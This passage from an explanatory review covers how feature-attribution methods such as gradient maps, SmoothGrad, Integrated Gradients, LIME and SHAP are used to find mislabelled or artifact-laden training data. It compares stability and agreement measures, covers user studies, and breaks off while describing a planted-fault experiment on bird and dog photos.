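# Reliability and human readability of feature-attribution explanations for data debugging

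## What feature attributions are and how they came to be used for debugging data

A feature attribution is a list of scores that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a document, or columns in a row of a spreadsheet. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over an image or as coloured highlighting over text, called a saliency map. They first made these maps to understand models whose workings nobody could read directly. Some of them then used the maps for data debugging, which means finding and correcting the training examples that cause a model's errors. For example, if the map for a photo of a wolf highlights the snow, there may be something wrong with the collection of wolf photos.

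### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

Most experiments on this subject use classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, which in a neural network are often millions of adjustable numbers.

To set the parameters, a developer collects training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with a recorded label, and chooses a loss $\ell$: a number that is small when the model's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ agrees with the recorded label and large when it does not. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 then costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

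$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This formula has no term for whether $y_i$ is correct. If someone labels a photo of a dog "bird", training adjusts the parameters toward predicting "bird" for that photo, just as it would for a photo of a bird.

The search uses gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast a result changes as one quantity changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The simplest saliency maps hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient of a class score with respect to the input.

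### From a gradient to a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is $w^\top x + b$ and the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at the image. So the map is

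$$M_c(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

A colour image has three values per pixel, and the method keeps the largest. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

These maps often look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked at why. They shifted an image so slightly that a person could see no difference, and the network went on classifying it correctly, yet the slopes at a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the resulting maps (the formula leaves out the absolute value):

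$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples changed little. The maps were judged by eye because there was no ground truth.

The plain gradient has another defect, which averaging over nearby images need not cure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, picks a neutral baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say), moves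 in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and adds up the slopes on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 in the toy network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the rest, so $x$ receives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the entire change in output. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. However, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero regardless of how the network used it. Smilkov and colleagues noticed the same problem in maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, where a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted if black is coded as zero.

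*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides random sets of words or image patches, records how the prediction changes, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added to those already known, over all possible orders of adding them. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its portion among its inputs, typically in proportion to what they contributed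 to it, and the total stays constant from layer to layer.

These methods can disagree even when they are applied correctly. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They and Lundberg and Lee both argued from axioms, listing properties that an attribution should have and proving that only one method in some class has them. The original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients later turned out to have counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied new proofs from four different sets of axioms.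 Even a sound proof of this kind does not show whether a method helps people find bad data faster.

### Why people expected maps to expose bad data

One example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows the reason for this hope. In a medical dataset, the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. Anyone scanning the predictions and raw records would have great trouble spotting the correlation, but an explanation would list "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction.

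"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example from 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online posts. A classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94 per cent right on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 per cent, not much better than chance. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6 per cent on the original test but 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so a developer going by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning then read LIME explanations and marked words to delete. After three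 rounds, which took just under eleven minutes of work in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

The best-known demonstration involves huskies and wolves. Researchers trained a classifier on 20 photos chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any heat maps, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, and the students answered the same questions about the same photos twice, so a longer look may account for some of the shift, though probably not most of it. The bigger limitation is that few faults would be easier to recognise in a heat map than a reliance on snow.

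People had been correcting models through explanations for some years by then. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys studies dating back to 2009, the earliest of which concern simple text classifiers. In the procedure it describes, a person inspects an explanation and gives feedback, which the developer then uses to update the model. Of the 15 studies surveyed, ten dealt with quirks already in the data, like the newsgroup headers. Only three dealt with wrong labels, and all three simulated the human feedback. As of 2021, then, the evidence that people could debug data this way mostly concerned one kind of fault.

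### Wrong labels, artifacts and harmful examples

A mislabelled example is a training example whose recorded label is wrong. Anyone competent can confirm the error by comparing the input with its label, then correct the label or drop the example, and retrain the model. Finding the errors is harder. Nobody rereads a hundred thousand examples, so someone debugging the data wants a ranking with the likely errors near the top.

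An artifact is a feature that is associated with a label in the training data but not in the real task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give the example of a dataset where every bird appears against blue sky. Each label may be correct, so checking examples one at a time won't reveal the artifact. Somebody has to notice the pattern across many examples. Relabelling won't help, so the developer has to remove the feature, as the crowd workers did with header words, or add examples that break the link, such as huskies in snow.

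A harmful example is one that makes the model worse on a chosen test, whether or not its label is wrong. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) call an example harmful if a small training step on it raises the loss on the test input. The same photo can therefore help with one test image and hurt with another. Someone debugging the data can find harmful examples by estimating their effect, or by removing them and retraining, which is slow but measures the effect directly. They can then remove, relabel or down-weight those examples and test the model again. Many mislabelled examples are harmful, though one wrong label among thousands may have no measurable effect.

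Some researchers count finding the cause of a problem as debugging. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also require a repair. The stricter usage has some merit, because a student who notices that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves still lacks the photos of wolves on grass that would help fix it.

### Attaching scores to inputs, examples, or parts of examples

A feature attribution describes the input given to the model, so a person has to infer what might be wrong with the training set. For example, someone who sees that an attribution map highlights snow might go and check the training photos of wolves. A wrong label is much harder to infer this way, because the error is not in the pixels and the map has no obvious spot to highlight.

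Training data attribution scores whole training examples instead. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a prediction or loss would change if one training example were weighted differently. Bacha and George describe what each approach leaves out. A feature-attribution map of a zebra photo may highlight the stripes without showing whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from something else in the training set. A list of influential training photos may include a picture without showing which region mattered. Training-feature attribution combines the two approaches by scoring how much each part of a training example affects a particular prediction.

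| Method | What receives a score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Parts of the input being classified | Which parts of this input produced this output? |
| Training data attribution | Whole training examples | Which training examples moved this prediction, and which way? |
| Training-feature attribution | Parts of a training example | Which part of this training example moved this prediction? |

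### Stability, faithfulness and readability

Whether anyone should act on an explanation depends on its stability, faithfulness and readability, which are easy to confuse. Stability is how consistent the explanation remains under changes that should not matter, such as an invisible change to the input or a new random seed. Faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model actually uses. Readability is whether someone looking at the explanation understands it correctly.

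A method that always puts its whole score on one fixed pixel, an example that comes up in *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023), would pass any test of stability, but its explanations would be worthless. An accurate explanation can also be unstable. The plain gradient gives the network's local slopes exactly, so if those slopes differ sharply between images that look identical, the maps will too. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the visual noise in these maps reflects something true about how networks classify. LIME can be unstable because it relies on random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to them, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in its output.

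A faithful explanation can still be unreadable. The complete weights of a linear model with thousands of features are perfectly faithful, because they are the model, but nobody can take them in. To keep its explanations readable, LIME limits the number of words it shows (ten in the crowd workers' task), which loses some accuracy. Maps that are readable but unfaithful are more worrying. Multiplying gradients by the image tends to produce crisp, attractive maps, but some of the crispness can come from the image itself. A sharp edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none.

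Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to check. One popular test hides the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls, but the score may fall because the network was never trained on images with missing pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. Someone debugging data may therefore be unable to tell whether a strange map comes from bad data or from the attribution method. Deliberately planting a fault, as in the husky experiment, partly solves this problem because the experimenter then knows what the map should show.

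### Measuring whether two maps match

Measuring stability only requires comparing two maps, but the result depends on the measure used. Adebayo and colleagues use the two common ones, SSIM for visual similarity and rank correlation for the ordering of features.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from research on image quality. For maps $A$ and $B$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, it is

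$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + k_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + k_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + k_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + k_2)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps get 1. On full-sized images, software computes the index in small windows and averages the results.

Rank correlation (here Spearman's) discards the scores and keeps their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other, and no scores tie, then

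$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It runs from 1 for the same order to $-1$ for the exact reverse. Now take two invented maps of nine pixels each:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.02 & 0.03\\ 0.04 & 0.90 & 0.05\\ 0.06 & 0.07 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.07 & 0.06\\ 0.05 & 0.90 & 0.04\\ 0.03 & 0.02 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

These look like the same picture, a bright dot on a dark field. Treated as a single window, with the usual constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009, they have an SSIM of 0.99. But the eight dim pixels are in reverse order, so the squared rank differences add up to 168 and the rank correlation is $-0.4$. The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the scores keep the order of $A$ but are spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the rank correlation with $A$ is 1, while the SSIM drops to 0.32.

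Like $A$ and $B$, real saliency maps can have a few strong pixels and many near zero, so the order of the near-zero pixels, which no viewer could see, may dominate the rank correlation. Neither number quite suits someone who will act only on the ten highest-scoring words. *The Generalizability of Explanations* also includes a measure restricted to the top-scoring features, which suits this use better.

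## Whether similar inputs get similar explanations

SSIM and rank correlation compare two maps, but using them to measure stability requires first deciding which inputs should get matching maps. Researchers have given several answers, the oldest of which is that inputs close together should have matching maps.

### The change in the map divided by the change in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, took their measure from calculus. Write $e(x)$ for the list of scores that a method gives for input $x$. The local Lipschitz measure is the largest value of one ratio over all inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

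$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Nobody can check every $x'$, so they searched for the worst one with an optimiser limited to 200 explanations (40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower). A tiny change makes no sense in spreadsheet columns that hold categories, so for data with such columns they compared each test example with its neighbours in the test set.

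LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for neighbouring inputs to a linear classifier, but their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring inputs to a small neural network. On handwritten digits, every method's explanations changed between similar inputs, LIME's most of all. For a photo of a bull mastiff, a search found an altered copy that a person could hardly tell from the original. The network's probability for the breed only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map changed a great deal.

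### A correct map that flips

An explanation method can produce a large ratio even when it works correctly. Suppose the model is $f(x) = \max(3x_1, 3x_2)$. At $(0.51, 0.49)$ the output is 1.53 and the gradient is $(3, 0)$, because a slight change in $x_2$ would not affect the output. At $(0.49, 0.51)$ the output is again 1.53, but the gradient is $(0, 3)$. The gradients are $3\sqrt2$ apart and the inputs are $0.02\sqrt2$ apart, so the ratio is 150. With points ten times closer to the diagonal, the ratio is 1,500, and it has no upper limit.

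Both maps are faithful. They differ because the model itself switches from one input to the other at the diagonal. Similarly, if a wolf classifier relied on snow or pine trees, whichever was stronger, its map could jump from snow to trees between two nearly identical photos. Anyone checking the training data would want to know about both cues.

Other methods give quite different ratios for the same two points:

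| Method | Scores at (0.51, 0.49) | Scores at (0.49, 0.51) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 150 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.53, 0) | (0, 1.53) | 76.5 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (1.67, 1.33) | (1.33, 1.67) | 17 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | (0.795, 0.735) | (0.735, 0.795) | 3 |

The Shapley value is steady here because it counts what each input would add if the other were missing, and either one alone produces nearly the whole output. SmoothGrad is steadier than the plain gradient because it averages over points on both sides of the diagonal. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, in general, SmoothGrad's ratio has an upper bound that falls as the noise gets wider and does not depend on the number of inputs. But the same averaging gives $x_2$ a score of 1.33 at a point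 where a small change in $x_2$ does not change the output.

The ratio also depends on units. Recording the inputs in hundredths, as 51 and 49, and rescaling the model to match lowers the gradient's ratio from 150 to 0.015. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola said that no single value is ideal and used the ratio only to compare methods. But the table shows that even these comparisons can involve different quantities, such as slopes and shares of the output.

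A stability score depends quite a lot on the model being explained, according to Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022). In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, they proved that SHAP and several other methods are guaranteed a certain degree of stability wherever the model is likely to be locally smooth.

### Attacks on saliency maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already shown that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can greatly alter its attribution map. They took 512 correctly classified photos from the ImageNet collection and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, searching for the change that would disturb the map most without altering the predicted class. One version of the search lowered the scores of the top pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as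 far as possible, and a third shifted the scores into a chosen region. In a photo of a trailer truck, the third version moved the highlighting to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 also changed the explanations. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000, though the maps kept much the same overall shape. The attack also worked on influence functions, displacing on average three of the five most influential training images.

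The explanation lies in second derivatives. After a small change $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is a table of how fast each slope changes as each input changes. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the map never moves. The next simplest model is $S = g(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum passed through a curve $g$, and there each score changes by the fraction

$$\frac{w^\top\delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

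If an attacker picks $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, every pixel's change moves the output in the same direction, so $w^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ weights are equal in size, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon\sqrt d$. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so $w^\top\delta$ is about $388\epsilon$. Random changes mostly cancel out, which leaves $w^\top\delta$ closer to $\epsilon$.

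Ghorbani and colleagues did not blame the maps. The maps differ, they wrote, because the network is fragile, just as in the max function.

Researchers now use such attacks to test new methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a variant of Integrated Gradients that was on average about 90 times more stable under attack on ImageNet than the next-best method. But someone cleaning a dataset seldom has an adversary, so small random noise is a more realistic test. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for stability under such noise, which equals 1 when the attributions do not change.

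### Letting the model decide which inputs are similar

If a model treats two neighbouring inputs differently, their explanations ought to differ. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, made this objection to the Lipschitz measure and trained a small network to illustrate it. Some slightly altered inputs kept their predicted class, while the network's hidden activations came to resemble those of the other class. Their three replacements share one formula:

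$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, the division in the numerator is feature by feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability. The measures differ in the distance $D$:

- Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input.
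- Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer.
- Relative output stability uses the change in the logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

Measuring changes as percentages removes the problem with units. No method was completely stable in tests on three tabular datasets (credit risk, bail and income), which used 100 test points and 50 altered copies of each point. SmoothGrad was the most stable, by 12.7 per cent on average.

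The max function also causes problems for these measures. The gradient's second score at the first point is zero, so its percentage change is undefined, and a program has to add a small constant, which then determines the result. The output is 1.53 at both points, so relative output stability divides by $\epsilon_{\min}$ and gives a faithful map an enormous instability score. Relative representation stability depends on how the network computes the function. If it uses $3x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - 3x_2)$, one hidden unit falls from 0.06 to 0, a change of 100 per cent. That makes the denominator about 18 times larger than in a network whose hidden units hold $3x_1$ and $3x_2$, although the two networks have identical outputs and maps.

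Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, wanted a score for the attribution method that would not depend on how well somebody had trained the model. They count $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if it is close by and the logit of the predicted class, $F_y$, is close as well:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the map for $x$ and the maps for such inputs. They produce the inputs by training a generative adversarial network for each image. This is a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Here the real ones are about 1,500 copies of a single photo. Ordinary noise was a poor substitute because it often changed the classification. In their example, about half the noisy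 copies were misclassified with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85 per cent with noise of up to 0.06.

They then trained a good and a bad model on each of three image datasets. On handwritten digits, the good model was 99 per cent accurate and the bad one 69 per cent. An older measure, which takes the largest difference between the maps of neighbouring training images, ranked the attribution methods differently for the good and bad models. The new measure ranked them in the same order for both.

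This is some evidence that the new measure isolates the method, but the max function shows a gap in the definition. The two points count as similar because they are close and have the same output, yet the gradient still does badly, since equal outputs can have different causes. The condition on outputs is also loose in practice, because Kiourti and colleagues set $\delta$ high. It is 5 for the generated images they show, and raising one logit by 5 with the others fixed multiplies the odds of that class by about 150. A person debugging data also wants to know about one particular model, good or bad, so a measure that is independent of the model is less useful to them than to someone choosing a method.

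### One input, several explanations

Different methods can give different explanations for the same input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists mostly looked at the top five to ten features, the order of those features and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

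The researchers based their measures on these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the common features that also have the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. Two other measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user picks.

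One study applied six explanation methods to four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photos, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, but the correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was higher on the criminal-justice data, but that dataset has only seven columns and the comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five columns out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not have fallen below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

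About two dozen researchers and practitioners compared pairs of differing explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that many methods compute different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. It proposes checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treat missing features alike, and then how far each method's result is from the one it gives with a larger computing budget. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as real disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that the treatment of missing features can matter even for a column that enters the model as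 a plain linear term. In its example, two common treatments give the column different scores because it is correlated with another column.

An apparent disagreement between explanations can help someone looking for bad data. In the max function, the gradient assigns $x_2$ no credit, while the Shapley value assigns it almost half. Together they show that $x_2$ would determine the output if $x_1$ disappeared. Similarly, a developer who removed snow from the wolf photos would want to know if the model would then rely on the pine trees.

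Attributions also depend on the kind of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially when one uses decision trees and the other is linear. An odd column at the top of the attribution ranking may therefore reflect the choice of model as much as the data.

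Then there are methods that vary from one run to the next because they rely on random samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method 50 times on one input, so that each feature has a spread of scores, and measure how little the spreads $p$ and $q$ of two features overlap:

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

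The separation between two features is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the length of the longest run of top features in which each feature is separated from the next by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9. For bell-shaped distributions of equal width, reaching 0.9 requires averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

On four tabular datasets, SHAP was usually more stable than LIME, and on two of them its scores hardly varied. LIME sometimes selected features reliably but ranked them unreliably. In customer-turnover data, its top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60 per cent of cases, but its top four in only about 30 per cent. That is good enough for someone who just wants a list of columns to inspect. Conti and colleagues warn that this measure, too, can give an unfaithful method a perfect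 score.

### When people judge the consistency of bird maps

All these measures compare numbers, but Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, asked people to judge the explanations. Participants saw five photos of one bird species, each with its saliency map, and rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the maps focused on the same part of the bird. The network had classified every photo correctly. The participants knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods, and each survey drew 20 to 25 responses.

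FullGrad, which combines gradients from every layer of the network, averaged 4.51. Most of the nine methods scored between 3.7 and 3.9. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from the last convolutional layer, came last with 3.22.

Another experiment nearly reversed that order. Participants saw an animal photo with four maps, one for each of the network's four most likely classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. They were right 43.9 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, the best result, and 23.7 per cent with FullGrad, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So FullGrad's maps, though the most consistent, gave people no usable sign of which class a map was for. One likely reason is that they trace the animal whatever the class. Such maps would look consistent across photos of one species but would be little help in finding a wrong label.

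The remaining experiment used misclassified photos. Participants saw one map for the true class and one for the predicted class, and rated whether the maps justified the mistake. They were lukewarm about every method. Average ratings ranged only from 3.11 to 3.38, with standard deviations above 1, so the ranking of the methods means little. These photos are the closest in the study to what a person debugging a model would look at.

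### Training a network to have steadier maps

If instability often belongs to the model, one remedy is to change the model. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, begin with a single-layer network $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, where $H$ is now a smooth curve. Its gradient map is $H'(s)\,w$ with $s = w^\top x$. For a second input with sum $s'$, the slopes $H'(s)$ and $H'(s')$ differ by at most the greatest curvature of $H$ times $|s'-s|$, and $|s'-s|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Therefore

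$$\|e(x')-e(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x'-x\|$$

Dividing both sides by $\|x'-x\|$ gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz ratio. The bound is low when the curvature and weights are small, but no such bound exists at a kink like the diagonal of the max function. In a single-layer network, every map is a scaled copy of $w$, so the bound only limits how much the map's intensity can change. The highlight can move from one part of an image to another, such as from snow to trees, only in a deeper network.

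The method starts from adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on images altered to raise its loss as much as possible. Bhusal and colleagues add a block after the first stage of the network. The block blurs the activations slightly, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original activations. They compared three versions of each network. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, followed by the relative output stability of the gradient maps, where lower is better.

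| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9%, 11.03 | 79.9%, 13.12 | 80.3%, 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 90.9%, 2.33 | 80.5%, 2.55 | 80.8%, 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3%, 2.74 | 70.8%, 2.88 | 66.6%, 2.77 |

By relative output stability, smoothing recovers some of the stability lost through adversarial training, but the ordinary network is still the most stable on all three datasets. By SSIM, however, the maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less than those of the ordinary ones when the researchers added noise to the images, and smoothing reduced the change further. The way relative output stability is calculated may explain part of this disagreement. It divides by the change in the network's output, which adversarial training makes smaller. Adversarial training also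 concentrates the map on fewer pixels, which leaves more near-zero scores to divide by.

In the user study, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for 20 images, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated on a five-point scale whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The ordinary network averaged 2.08, the adversarial one 2.99 and the smoothed one 3.33. For "I trust the model's classification", the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively. In a side-by-side choice, 58 per cent found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible.

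People strongly preferred the cleaner maps. They also put more trust in the classifications of networks that were about ten points less accurate on both datasets in the study. Participants did not have to find a mistake or predict an output, so their ratings show that the maps looked convincing, but not whether anyone understood the networks better. Retraining a network to get steadier maps also creates a problem for data debugging, because the new maps describe a different network, which may not have learned the same things from the faulty data.

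### What a stability score can tell someone looking for bad data

Variation between runs is the easiest kind to act on. The model and the input are fixed, so the variation must come from the explanation method. If LIME's top words change from run to run, using more samples may stabilize them, and it makes sense to wait until they are stable before searching the training set for them.

Differences between the explanations of similar inputs are harder to interpret, since they may come from the explanation method or from the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a network that relies partly on background noise, and more in some images than in others. They argued that an explanation should leave out such unstable features when the reader wants to understand the subject matter. Including them is probably reasonable for debugging, because a developer who discards every unstable explanation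 may lose evidence of an artifact that the model uses only occasionally.

Explanations can score well on stability even when the data are flawed. If every photo of one class has a date stamp in the same corner and the network relies on it, faithful maps could be very stable. A low stability score also does not mean that a method is wrong. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on models simple enough for the true attributions to be known, and LIME was both the least stable and the most accurate.

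Agarwal, Kiourti, Conti, Bhusal and their colleagues all tested stability without deliberately adding faults to the training data, so their results cannot show whether more stable attribution maps make faults easier to find. Testing this requires corrupting some labels and checking whether the maps change.

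## The flipped-label experiment with birds and dogs

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, shuffled all the labels in a training set to find out which maps depend on the labels at all. Two years later, a team with Adebayo as lead author tested a more realistic case by flipping a tenth of the labels in a set of bird and dog photos.

### Training on shuffled labels

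The data randomization test trains two networks of the same design on the same images, one with the real labels and the other with shuffled labels. The second network trains until its answers match more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Because these labels have nothing to do with the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then use both networks to make attribution maps for the same test images. If the maps match, the method isn't explaining how images relate to labels. For example, if maps for CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they never explained the diagnoses.

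On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, also produced different maps, but they still highlighted most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed mainly in the signs of their scores. The digit's shape was still clearly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

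The shape survives because both methods multiply by pixel values, which are zero in the background. Take an image in which a share $s$ of the pixels is ink with value 1, and two networks whose gradients are unrelated random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The signed maps have a correlation of 0. Once the signs are gone, the correlation is

$$\frac{2(1-s)}{\pi-2s}$$

which comes to 0.58 if a fifth of the image is ink. Both maps trace the digit, and they have nothing else in common.

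### Four planted faults

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted four kinds of fault, then compared attribution maps and ran a user study. The comparison and the user study used different versions of each fault.

| Fault | Map comparisons | User study |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Every bird against sky, every dog in a bamboo forest | Each dog breed on its own background |
| Wrong labels | 10 per cent of labels flipped | All labels randomized |
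| Damaged weights | Layers reset to random values, from the top down | Top layer reset |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Clothing pictures shown to networks trained on other images | Dog breeds that were not in the training data |

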